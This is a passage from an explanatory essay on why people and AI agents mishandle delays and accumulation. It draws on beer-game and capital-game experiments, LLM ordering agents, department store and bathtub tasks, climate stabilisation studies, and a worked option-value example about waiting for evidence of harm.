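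The best evidence for this comes from a game in which the player has no partners to distrust. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment in which one person manages the part of a simulated economy that makes capital equipment, such as factory machines. Orders come from firms that make consumer goods and from the capital sector itself, which needs machines to make machines. The player decides how much new capacity to order. New capacity arrives after a construction delay, while old capacity gradually wears out.

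This player has perfect information and as much time as needed for each decision. Too much capacity is penalized the same as too little. Players still produced large cycles in response to demand that did not cycle, and the same kind of ordering rule explained an average of 85% of the variation in their decisions. They underestimated the delay and failed to allow for capacity already on order. They also tended to miss the reinforcing loop, in which ordering more machines to meet demand adds to that demand. *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System* (Sterman, 1988) showed that players' rules could even produce chaos, in which the swings never settle into a regular cycle and a tiny difference at the start eventually leads to a completely different path.

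Supply-line neglect therefore doesn't depend on untrustworthy partners, hidden information or too little time. The capital game has a reinforcing loop that enlarges any mistake, which makes it harder than the beer game in that respect. As a result, it can't show how much each cause contributes when people play together.

### Do real organisations forget what they have ordered?

Sterman found it implausible that managers in real firms forget their own orders, which any competent purchasing department can look up. He thought the problem was that nobody knows how much all the firms together have on order. In commercial construction, for example, each developer knows what it is building but knows little about its competitors' plans. If they all respond to the same shortage of offices, they can build far too many, even if each one accounts perfectly for its own supply line.

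The same thing could happen when people correct a slow harm. If ten towns each respond to a regional shortage of nurses by opening a training school, the region will still end up with a surplus even if every council counts its own trainees. A single list of all the training places already opened would help more than better judgement in any one town.

American production figures from 1947 to 1987 fit the pattern of the game. After removing the long-term trend, Sterman found that output of materials typically varied by about 10%, compared with 6% for consumer goods, and lagged behind consumer goods output. This shows that amplification occurs in real supply chains, but not that neglect of the supply line causes it, because large, infrequent orders and changing prices can also amplify swings.

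### Can AI systems do better?

Counting what is on order is simple arithmetic, so an AI system might do it easily. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the game's four roles and compared its costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students playing under the same conditions. The best set-up, which gave Qwen-3 4B, a small model from 2025, a budget limit, shared information and carefully chosen instructions, had costs up to 80% lower than the student teams'. Without any of that help, the same model's costs were still 77% lower than the students' and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower, while earlier models' costs were about twice as high as the students'.

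The results varied a lot between runs, even though Long and colleagues kept customer demand and instructions the same. Over 30 runs without extra help, the standard deviation of the cost was 26% of the average for Qwen-3 4B, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. A company might accept this much variation for a product it reorders every week, but a society correcting a slow harm gets only one run.

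Asking the model for each order 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the runs more alike. Long and colleagues conclude that the models had no stable ordering policy and made systematic errors, such as over-reacting to backlogs and neglecting beer already on its way. A fixed budget, which prevents huge panic orders, cut costs by 25% to 41% in three of the models. Further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain improved reliability the most.

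Other studies found similar errors in models from 2024 and 2025. All five models tested in *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) amplified orders up the chain. Jiang and colleagues repeated Croson and Donohue's experiment with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, which underweighted the supply line in every condition. When a more capable model replaced a single agent at the wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own costs but raised those of the whole chain. The game rewarded each agent for minimising its own costs, which makes this result less surprising.

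Newer models mostly do better. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four current models in a version of the game with daily orders and known demand. They left the beer game's name out of the instructions so that the models would be less likely to recall the famous exercise. The table compares their estimates for these models with those for people. The ranges cover the four positions in the chain, and the comparison is rough because the studies used slightly different statistical methods.

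| Study | Players | Share of the supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sterman | Students and executives | 34% |
| Croson and Donohue | Students who knew the demand pattern | about 13% |
| Croson and Donohue | Students who also saw everyone's stock | about 15% |
| Croson and Donohue | Logistics professionals | about 9% |
| Joo and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% |
| Joo and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% |
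| Joo and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% |
| Joo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% |

At two of the four positions, Sonnet ordered more when more was already on its way, although its instructions listed the exact amount on order every day. In normal conditions, all four models still had lower costs than a simulated chain that used the average ordering rule of Sterman's players. But their costs were 4% to 77% higher than those of a fixed rule that counts the whole supply line and could run in a spreadsheet. Joo and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting and on only ten patterns of demand, so the same models might do better with more computation.

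Joo and colleagues also tested anticipatory correction. Six days before a typhoon might close the port that supplied the chain, the agents received a warning of a 50% chance of closure. Four days later, an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Only the importer received its goods through the port, and under the best fixed rule it raised its target stock by half the expected shortage. This saved a little money on average.

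Three of the four models over-reacted. They ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as they would have under a rule that covered the whole expected shortage, and even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up. On average the warning raised costs for all four models. The increase was clear for Opus and Sonnet, which paid more on all ten patterns of demand, but could have been due to chance for the other two. Sonnet, which counted the least of its supply line, lost the most. It kept placing extra orders while the port was closed and nothing could get through.

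So a forecast can make correction worse if the corrector responds too strongly to it, even when the stated probability is accurate. These agents also knew the length of the delay, the amount on order and the true chance of a closure, whereas people trying to correct a slow harm often have to guess all three. An AI system might help by finding the remedies that different agencies and firms have already started, but none of these experiments tested that.

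## Do people misunderstand how things accumulate?

A supply line is a stock, because each order adds to it and each delivery draws it down. So players in the beer game may lose track of their orders because they don't understand stocks in general. Researchers have studied this possibility with much simpler tasks that have one inflow, one outflow, no delays and no partners.

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, then asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub would change. The patterns were simple, but fewer than half of the students answered correctly. Researchers use the term "stock-flow failure" for errors in inferring how a stock behaves from its inflow and outflow.

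### The department store task

Sterman published another test, the department store task, in 2002. People see a graph with two curves that show how many shoppers enter and leave a store each minute over half an hour. They have to find the minute when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest.

None of this requires calculation. The store fills while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two curves cross, in minute 13. It empties from then on, so it must be emptiest in either the first minute or the last. The area between the curves is twice as large after the crossing as before it, which means that more people left after minute 13 than the store had gained by then. The store is therefore emptiest in minute 30.

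A 12-minute version, with an assumed 20 people in the store at the start, makes the reasoning easy to check with numbers. The task doesn't give a starting number, but the answers are the same whatever it is.

| Minute | Enter | Leave | Change | In the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | 29 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 30 |
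| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 30 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | 17 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 |

The number of people entering the store peaks in minute 4, and the net gain, entries minus exits, peaks in minute 2. But the number of people inside keeps rising until minute 7, when the number leaving catches up with the number entering.

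Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave the half-hour version to 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT. All had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all could read the graph, since 96% found the minute when the most people entered and 95% found the minute when the most people left. But only 44% found the minute when the most people were inside, and 31% found the minute when the fewest were.

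### The correlation heuristic

29% of the students wrongly chose minute 8 as the fullest, when the number entering exceeded the number leaving by the widest margin. For the emptiest minute, 30% wrongly chose minute 17, when the store was losing people fastest. Most of these students had evidently compared the two curves, but they mistook how fast the store was filling for the number of people inside. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock looks like the flow that feeds it.

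In a direct test, 282 MIT students drew the number of people in a store underneath a graph of the flows of people entering and leaving. Each student received one of eight flow patterns. When both flows were constant, 83% drew the correct shape, but when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve, only 19% did. Overall, 54% were correct, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the flows. Some students drew the crowd growing while more people were leaving than entering.

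The heuristic sometimes works. If the net inflow (inflow minus outflow) grows exponentially, the stock eventually grows at the same rate and the two curves look alike. They stop looking alike when the growth slows, just as a bathtub can keep filling after someone turns down the tap.

The correlation heuristic could mislead people who are correcting a slow harm, especially soon after the remedy begins. A stock keeps growing until its net inflow falls to zero, which may be long after the net inflow peaked. Someone using the heuristic would see the inflow drop, conclude that the harm was shrinking, and perhaps relax the remedy while the harm was still growing.

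### Do people lack the concept, or does the task mislead them?

Cronin and colleagues tested several less worrying explanations. They gave 271 students the 12-minute version as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or sentences. With the bar chart, 69% correctly identified the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 47% to 54% in the other formats, but the difference between bars and lines could have been due to chance. Replacing the store with a bathtub or two moving cars made no clear difference. However, those groups had only 13 to 18 people each, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

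Motivation did not help much. The researchers told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once all their answers were right, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. Only 16% identified the minute when the stock was highest on the first try, about the same as students with no such incentive. They learned after each attempt which answers were wrong, but needed 4.6 attempts on average to get both stock questions right, and a few had not done so by the end of the hour.

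Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research* (2013), argue that the task itself misleads people. The two easy questions prompt them to look for peaks, which are prominent in the jagged curves. The "Can't be determined" box suggests that the question may have no answer. The question about the emptiest minute is hard enough to make people doubt themselves. Anyone who tries to keep a running total gets stuck immediately because the starting number is missing.

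They gave revised versions to students in Helsinki. The most important change was to ask directly when the number of people in the store rose and when it fell. Another was to ask for a written explanation of how the store's manager could use the graph. In three of their four experiments, they randomly gave some of the students the original task for comparison. This table shows how many found the fullest minute:

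| Changes to the task | Revised task | Original task, same experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question first, no "Can't be determined" box, smoother curves | 88% | 41% |
| Direct question first, no box | 90% | not tested |
| Direct question split in two, no box | 58% | 57% |
| Written explanation | 70% | 44% |
| No question about the emptiest minute | 69% | 44% |
| Written explanation and no question about the emptiest minute | 55% | 44% |

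The first result is strong evidence that the form of the task matters a lot. The share who found the emptiest minute also rose, from 24% to 72%. But the other results don't fit together well. The versions that scored 90% and 58% differed only in whether the direct question came in one part or two, and in which students took them. Asking for an explanation and dropping the hardest question each seemed to help, but doing both brought no significant gain. With about 50 students in each of those groups, some of the differences may be due to chance.

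The "Can't be determined" box can explain only part of the original failure. In the MIT study, 17% of participants ticked it for the fullest minute and 25% for the emptiest. Even if all of them would otherwise have answered correctly, the scores would have risen only to 61% and 56%.

The direct question also contains a large hint, that the number of people in the store rose and then fell. Anyone who works out when the rise ended has found the fullest minute. Hämäläinen and colleagues could reply that working this out is what understanding accumulation means, and 81% and 89% of the students answered correctly in the two versions that asked the question in one part. But in the version with two separate questions, 75% correctly identified when the number was rising, so at least 17% of the students knew this and still got the fullest minute wrong.

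A 2012 study, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, also attributes the errors to the format. It tested 277 people aged 18 to 75 from a range of occupations, and about 80% solved the problems when they were presented only in words. Small changes, such as giving the initial stock, also cut errors substantially. Using words can't be the whole remedy, since the students who read the 12-minute task as sentences did no better than those who saw it as a graph. Those sentences still listed 24 numbers, though, so a simpler description might have worked better.

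Trouble seeing the graph doesn't explain these errors well. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) showed 957 online participants 18 graphs and asked which of the two areas between the curves was larger. Participants were right about 98% of the time. Each then did the department store task with one of the graphs, and only 18% found the minute when the store held the most people, while 13% found the minute when it held the fewest. People who were better at comparing the areas did no better on these questions. Participants could see the information they needed but didn't know, or didn't notice, that it was relevant.

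What people pay attention to seems to matter more. Gonzalez and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people thought aloud as they worked, and most concentrated on the peaks. In another, participants did better after researchers primed them to look at the whole picture instead of the details.

The best evidence that some people lack the concept comes from an even simpler exercise. Cronin and colleagues told 37 undergraduates that a store starts empty and that 10 people enter and 5 leave every minute, then asked how many people were in the store in each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. This exercise had no misleading peaks and no missing starting number. A few students may have misread the question as asking for the change each minute, but in the next task none of the 18 could find the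 minute when the store was fullest.

So both sides are partly right. The 44% score underestimates how many people can reason about accumulation, because many more succeed when someone points them to the relevant comparison. But a substantial minority don't seem to grasp the idea firmly, and the share may be larger outside technical universities. For correcting slow harms, performance without hints may be the more relevant measure, because a graph of yearly emissions or training places doesn't normally come with a question about whether the total is still rising.

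### Do the tasks predict how well people manage a stock?

Someone could fail the department store task and still manage a warehouse well. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker tested whether the two abilities are connected, using 79 final-year students at a German business school. The students first played a computer game in which they managed a factory's stock of pump bodies for 26 simulated weeks. Each week they chose how many to start making, and the finished goods reached the warehouse in the fourth week. Running out drove customers away, while holding too much stock cost money. Afterwards the students did a set of accumulation tasks, including versions of the bathtub and department store tasks, and scored 49% on average.

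Many players managed the stock badly. Simply starting production of whatever customers had ordered that week would have cost about €147,000, and 33 of the 72 players with usable results did worse. A rule that accounts for goods already in production, like the one Sterman used for the beer game, would have made a small profit.

Students who scored better on the accumulation tasks tended to have lower costs, but the correlation was moderate (−0.31), and the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation. Strohhecker then controlled for intelligence, measured by the school's entrance test, and for economic knowledge, measured by course grades. Among the 63 students with complete records, the link shrank from −0.28 to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant.

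The accumulation tasks may mostly measure general ability. But intelligent people may manage stocks better partly because they understand accumulation, in which case controlling for intelligence removes some of the effect the study was meant to detect. The sample is also too small to settle the matter, since the data are compatible with a true link of −0.28. At most, the study shows that these scores only weakly predict who will manage a stock well.

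Teaching improves the scores. In *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?* (2010), Sterman tested the effect of an introductory system dynamics course on MIT graduate students. Their performance improved greatly, and fewer of them used the correlation heuristic, although a minority still did. This suggests that people can learn the concept, but these were highly educated students taking a course on exactly this subject. Given the weak link between scores and performance in Strohhecker's game, better scores may not lead to much better management.

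### A real stock that is running out

Social Security, the US public pension system, offers a test outside the classroom. Payroll taxes flow into its trust funds and benefits flow out. Because benefits now exceed income, the system's trustees expect the funds to run out around 2034. Taxes would keep coming in after that and cover 75% to 80% of promised benefits.

In *Inflow Neglect*, Weber, Spiller and colleagues (2025) told 1,001 Americans when the funds would run out and showed them a graph of either the balance or the yearly income and spending. They then asked what would happen to benefits if the government did nothing to raise more tax. Of those who saw the balance, 64% expected benefits to stop completely, compared with 56% of those who saw income and spending.

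The correlation heuristic doesn't seem to explain this mistake. In another experiment, some people saw a graph of income minus spending, which slopes downwards much like the balance. If people were copying the shape of the graph, this one should have made them as pessimistic as the balance graph did. Instead, their answers were close to those of people who saw income and spending separately. Weber and colleagues argue that people focus on the shrinking balance and forget that money is still coming in, an error they call inflow neglect.

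Misunderstanding accumulation can make people too complacent or too gloomy. Someone who expects carbon dioxide in the air to fall as soon as emissions do may support too little action, while someone who thinks pensions will vanish in 2034 may support drastic measures to prevent it.

Prompting people to think about payroll taxes reduced the mistake considerably. In two further experiments, with about 3,000 people in total, the researchers asked whether Social Security would go on collecting these taxes after the funds ran out, and what it would do with the money. About 90% answered that the taxes would continue. In the two experiments, 66% and 62% of people expected benefits to stop when these questions came after the one about benefits, compared with 43% and 39% when they came first. The prompt contained no new facts, so nearly a quarter of the participants must have already known enough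 to avoid the mistake but didn't use that knowledge without the prompt.

Some of the remaining pessimists may have distrusted the government rather than misunderstood the arithmetic. A final experiment avoided politics by describing a battery company that was selling from its inventory faster than it could make new batteries. Asking participants about production first cut from 41% to 23% the share who thought shipments would stop when the inventory ran out. Agencies that publish figures on a slow harm could, at almost no cost, add a similar question about what is still flowing in and out, but these results suggest that a sizeable minority would still draw the wrong conclusion.

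## When is it reasonable to wait for evidence of harm?

People who believe that atmospheric carbon dioxide falls as soon as emissions do have a reason to prefer wait-and-see, a policy of postponing action until harm is evident. In a 2007 survey, 54% of Americans wanted to wait or go slowly on cutting emissions, as did larger majorities in Russia, China and India.

Sterman (2011) points out in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* that wait-and-see works well for a kettle. The whistle sounds almost as soon as the water boils, and the boiling stops almost as soon as someone takes the kettle off the heat. Waiting would be equally safe with the climate only if every step were quick: from noticing harm to passing laws, from laws to lower emissions, from emissions to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and from there to temperatures, ice sheets and harvests. Sterman argued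 that every step involves long delays. More recent research has shortened the estimate of one of them, but the largest objection to waiting is that carbon dioxide builds up in the meantime.

### The climate stabilisation task

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether highly educated people understand this build-up. They gave 212 MIT graduate students a description of the carbon cycle from a summary for policymakers by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. In one version, a graph showed atmospheric carbon dioxide rising to 400 parts per million, about 8% above its level in 2000, and levelling off by 2100. The students sketched how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants would remove each year, and then the emissions that would make the level stop rising.

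The students knew from the description that emissions at the time were about twice as large as removal. Emissions had to fall to equal whatever removal they drew for the level in the air to stabilize. But 84% drew paths that violated conservation of matter, and 63% kept emissions above removal even once the level was supposed to be stable. A typical student drew emissions that rose and then flattened out, like the curve for the amount in the air. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

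A later version of the task shows how large this mistake is. It put emissions at about 36 billion tonnes a year and removal at about 18 billion. If emissions were frozen and removal stayed the same, the increase would stop speeding up, but the air would still gain 18 billion tonnes every year, or roughly 2.3 parts per million.

### Can people learn to get it right?

That later version comes from *Knowing how and knowing when* (Sterner, Adawi and colleagues, 2019), which tested it on 214 people taking an online course on sustainability. Participants chose between ready-made graphs, and only 21% picked the correct one. The researchers then asked some of them directly how emissions and removal must compare for the level to stabilise, and 54% answered correctly. Others answered the same question about a bathtub, and 70% got it right. Yet when the bathtub group returned to the climate graphs a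 moment later, only 29% chose correctly. As with the department store task, many people knew the principle but didn't see that it applied.

In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018) had more success with group discussion. Their 141 participants, staff and students at an Australian university, first chose a graph alone, then spent ten minutes either reflecting alone or discussing the answers in pairs or groups of four in an anonymous online chat. The table compares the two studies. For pairs and groups, the last column shows the share whose joint decision was correct.

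| Study | Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterner and colleagues | Answering a question about carbon flows | 26% | 24% |
| Sterner and colleagues | Answering a question about a bathtub | 17% | 29% |
| Sterner and colleagues | Reading a bathtub explanation | 22% | 30% |
| Xie and colleagues | Reflecting alone | 38% | 38% |
| Xie and colleagues | Discussion in pairs | 53% | 65% |
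| Xie and colleagues | Discussion in fours | 41% | 75% |

Only groups of four improved by clearly more than chance would explain. Some of this improvement came from people going along with a better-informed member, since 61% of group members gave the right answer when asked for their own view afterwards. But two groups reached the right answer even though none of their members had started with it. Of the people told to reflect alone, 80% typed nothing. With only 20 groups of each size, the study may have missed a real benefit for pairs.

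An analogy can also improve answers without improving understanding. In *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) compared lines drawn by 202 psychology students, who were asked for emissions that would stabilize the climate, spending that would stabilize a debt, or emissions with the debt as an analogy. In the plain climate task, the share of lines sloping up exceeded the share sloping down by an estimated 40 to 69 percentage points. With the debt analogy, the estimate ranged from 8 points more sloping down to 40 points more sloping up. But the students may have reasoned only that debt is bad and spending should fall. The researchers also pooled studies run at different times, so most students were not randomly assigned to a version.

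### Does the mistake make people want to wait?

Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that low support for cutting emissions may come more from this misunderstanding than from impatience or doubt about the risks. If so, people who fail the task should be more likely to favour waiting. The follow-up studies have found no clear sign of this, although none was well designed to detect it.

In Sterner and colleagues' study, about four in five participants failed the task, yet 93% of those who answered a policy question wanted strong action immediately. People therefore don't need to pass the task to support action. But so few people favoured waiting that the researchers couldn't test whether failing makes waiting more attractive. In Xie and colleagues' sample, 69% initially wanted to act now, 31% wanted to go slowly and nobody wanted to wait. Correct answers did not significantly predict participants'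 views afterwards, but the result was close enough to the usual threshold (p = 0.066) that a modest link remains possible.

A better test is to ask people how much they would cut emissions. In their master's thesis, *Knowing More than You Think*, Ferring and Reckermann (2019) asked 131 Swedish engineering students this question. On average, the students wanted to cut fossil fuel emissions by 36% by 2030 and 69% by 2050. Their answers showed no visible trend when plotted against their scores on the accumulation tasks. The sample was small and all the students wanted some reduction, so this is weak evidence too.

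The mistakes don't all favour delay. About 7.5% of Sterner and colleagues' participants overestimated the cut needed to stabilise the level, because they thought emissions would first have to fall below removal to make up for past excesses.

Understanding how a system works can change people's decisions in a simulation. In *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017) asked people to at least double the size of a simulated economy by setting yearly growth targets. Growth caused warming, which later reduced growth, and past a certain point no target could make the economy grow. People who learned about these links at the start came closer to the best strategy and avoided dangerous warming. However, they were protecting their own scores and didn't have to pay taxes or win elections.

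Feelings may matter more than knowledge for what people intend to do in real life. In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, participants in 39 sessions played negotiators at climate talks and tested their pledges on a computer model. Those who felt more urgency afterward also became more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not associated with greater willingness. Only 42% of the 2,042 participants provided usable surveys, and some had chosen to attend.

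There is better evidence for the influence of ideology, cost and trust. Sterman cites a survey in which 81% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans agreed that global warming was happening. A difference in skill with bathtub problems is unlikely to explain a gap that large. On cost, 89% of respondents in a poll of 130,000 people in 125 countries, described in Green Queen's *Study*, wanted more political action on climate, but only 69% would give up 1% of their household income for it. *Political trust and the relationship between climate change beliefs and support for fossil fuel taxes* (Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin, 2019) found that, across 23 European countries, belief in climate change translated into support for these taxes more strongly among people who trusted politicians and political institutions.

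Misunderstanding accumulation is common, but it probably isn't the main reason people favour waiting. Correcting it may still help them judge how large a cut is needed. To test properly whether the misunderstanding leads people to favour waiting, researchers could teach how accumulation works to a random half of a politically mixed sample and compare the two halves' views on policy.

### How long does warming continue after emissions stop?

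Older accounts of the climate included a long delay between stabilising carbon dioxide and stabilising temperature. In 2007 the IPCC projected that, even if the air's composition stayed as it was in 2000, the 2090s would be about 0.6°C warmer than 1980–1999. Many people took this to mean that decades of further warming were unavoidable.

But keeping the concentration constant requires continued emissions, to replace what the oceans and land absorb. If emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, the concentration begins to fall. Two slow processes then roughly cancel out. As the deep ocean continues to warm, it takes up less heat from the surface, which tends to raise surface temperatures. The oceans and plants also continue to absorb carbon dioxide, which tends to lower surface temperatures.

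In *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, MacDougall and colleagues (2020) compared 18 models' projections of global temperature after carbon dioxide emissions stop. After fifty years, the projected temperature was on average 0.07°C lower than when emissions stopped, with a range from 0.36°C lower to 0.29°C higher. In its 2021 report, the IPCC also judged that further warming would be close to zero over the following decades, with some uncertainty in both directions.

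This removes one argument against waiting, because the temperature responds to net zero much sooner than people once thought. But after temperatures stop rising, they stay near their peak for centuries unless people remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted adds about 0.45°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, waiting ten years before starting to cut adds about 0.18°C that would be hard to reverse.

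The social delays now matter most for temperature. Sterman lists the time people need to spread scientific findings, change their opinions, pass laws, develop technology and replace existing equipment. If the world decides that warming has become intolerable and then cuts emissions steadily to zero over 30 years, it will emit another 600 billion tonnes and cause about 0.27°C of further warming.

Sea level responds to warming very slowly because ice sheets and the deep ocean take so long to adjust. The IPCC projected in 2021 that the sea would rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stopped at 1.5°C. Anyone who waited for most of that rise before acting would be far too late.

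### Why waiting can be worth it

The general case for waiting is that people may learn that the harm is imaginary, or find a cheaper remedy, before they have to spend the money. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations* (1996), Wigley, Richels and Edmonds similarly argued that cutting emissions later could be cheaper because existing power stations could reach the end of their working lives and technology would improve. They also warned against doing nothing, since cheaper technology would require research and new power stations would lock in emissions for decades.

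Option value is the value of keeping a choice open so that one can use later information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards. If better information about the area's value will arrive later, developing it now gives up the chance to use that information. Developing today therefore has to offer more than a positive expected profit to be worthwhile, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, showing that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

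Both sides of a dispute about slow harm can argue from irreversibility. Pollution may be irreversible, which favours acting early, but money spent on a new factory cannot be recovered, which favours waiting. Which consideration is stronger depends on the numbers in each case.

Suppose a factory discharges a solvent into a lake, and there is a 50% chance that the solvent is harmful. A study will settle the question in ten years. Rebuilding the factory to avoid the solvent would cost €60 million, which could not be recovered. If the solvent is harmful, discharging it during the study will do €20 million of damage in that decade. The damage will end when the discharge does if the solvent breaks down quickly, but if it never breaks down, the solvent already in the lake will keep doing €20 million of damage every decade, for a total of €200 million over a century.

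The town could rebuild now, or wait for the study and rebuild only if the solvent is harmful. It could also pay €25 million to have the waste taken away for ten years while it waits. These are the average costs in millions of euros, treating future money as equal to present money:

| Choice | Solvent breaks down quickly | Solvent never breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild now | 60 | 60 |
| Wait for the study | 40 | 130 |
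| Remove the waste while waiting | 55 | 55 |

Waiting is the best choice when the solvent breaks down and the worst when it doesn't. In the first case, waiting costs an average of €40 million, because there is a 50% chance that the town won't need to rebuild at all. Rebuilding now costs €60 million, and never rebuilding costs an average of €100 million over a century. A town that compared only these last two options would rebuild now and spend an average of €20 million more than if it had waited. That difference is the option value of waiting.

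If the solvent never breaks down, the town can't undo releasing it into the lake. Removing the waste is then the best choice because it prevents a permanent stock from building up, and the town can stop paying for removal if the study finds no harm. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's original argument, and it shows that it's possible to wait for information without allowing the possible harm to continue.

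The result also depends on how much the town discounts future costs. At 1% a year, waiting costs €90 million if the solvent is permanent, which is still more than rebuilding now. At 3%, waiting costs €54 million, which is less than rebuilding but more than the €47 million for removing the waste. So two people can agree on all the facts about a permanent harm and still disagree about waiting because they value later generations differently. Sterman objects that ordinary discounting gives almost no weight to a catastrophe far enough in the future, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

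### Four things to check before waiting

A simple condition covers the choice between waiting and using the full remedy now. Let p be the chance that the harm is real, D the extra damage from waiting if it is, C the cost of a remedy that nobody can recover, and q the chance that waiting will settle the question. If the town would rebuild anyway after an inconclusive study, waiting is better when

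p · D < q · (1 − p) · C

The left side is the average damage from waiting, and the right side is the average saving from discovering that the remedy is unnecessary. For the solvent that breaks down, waiting is justified only if the study has more than a one-in-three chance of settling the question. Waiting is not justified for the permanent solvent while the discharge continues, even if the study is certain to succeed.

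**Speed of accumulation.** D depends first on how much the stock will grow before a remedy takes effect, compared with the level that does serious damage. There is time to study a stock that is far below that level and growing by 1% a year, but there may not be if it doubles every few years.

Whether it is reasonable to wait depends partly on how fast the stock would shrink if the inflow stopped. Methane in the air has a lifetime of about 12 years, so most of the harm from delaying a cut fades within a few decades, apart from lasting effects such as melted ice. Part of each tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years, so a ten-year delay in cutting it is much harder to correct than the same delay for methane.

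**Correction lag.** Harm can continue after the evidence arrives, because deciding and acting on it also take time. If the council in the example takes another ten years to accept the study, D doubles to €40 million even for the solvent that breaks down, and waiting is worthwhile only if the study has at least a two-in-three chance of success. With leaded petrol, the decision and the phase-out together took more than two decades. If damage becomes irreversible beyond a certain level, the correction must be complete before that level is reached.

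Anyone who proposes waiting should be able to name the evidence they expect, when it will arrive and which result would change the decision. If no result would change it, q is zero and waiting only adds damage. Some evidence also comes only from acting. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, partly because people kept buying them and manufacturers learned from making more. If every country had waited for cheap panels before buying any, the price would have fallen much more slowly.

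## Do people learn to handle delays with experience?

People can correct a problem gradually without getting the remedy right the first time, as long as they learn from their mistakes. Many early experiments on delay gave participants little chance to learn. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, for example, found that people directing crews against simulated forest fires made worse decisions when reports reached them late. But these people had little or no training in fighting fires. A fairer test would let people repeat a task that suits their background.

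### Launching a product five times

Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, ran such a test with 122 MIT students, mostly management students with several years of business experience. Each student managed a simulated company launching a new product against one competitor. Every quarter for ten simulated years, the student set a price and a target for production capacity. Capacity took a year, on average, to adjust to the target.

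Sales of a new product often surge and then collapse. Early buyers tell their friends, so sales grow faster and faster until most people who want the product have it. After that, companies can sell only replacements. Atari's video game sales grew from $35 million in 1976 to over $2 billion within seven years, but the business lost $539 million in 1983 as the market filled up. The students had to add capacity early in the boom and stop well before the bust.

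One student's log from a first game shows repeated increases in the capacity target as sales grew, despite three vows to stop. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million units in the 12th quarter, but the student went on raising the target to 5 million. Capacity peaked at 3.7 million in the 18th quarter, just as orders reached their lowest point. By the 21st quarter the company had lost $475 million. The student's overall profits were still slightly better than average.

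Nearly all the students played five times. The games differed only in how strongly buyers influenced other people and how soon the product needed replacing. The students had no time limit, saw full and accurate results after every decision, and earned marks for their profits. Paich and Sterman compared them with a simple rule that targeted half the market, projected the latest growth in sales about three quarters ahead, adjusted for unfilled orders and set the price 25% above cost. The rule did not account for the coming bust.

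On average, the students earned 13% as much as the rule in their first game and 63% as much in their fifth. Their profits were no higher in the fifth game than in the fourth, so they had almost stopped improving by then, and 83% of them still earned less than the rule. The comparison is slightly biased toward the rule, because Paich and Sterman tuned it on the same five markets the students faced.

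The students did worst in the markets with the sharpest booms and busts. In the hardest market they lost an average of $121 million while the rule made $229 million, and in the easiest they made $605 million while the rule made $922 million. Paich and Sterman found no sign that practice helped most in the hard markets, as it should have if the students had been learning how booms work.

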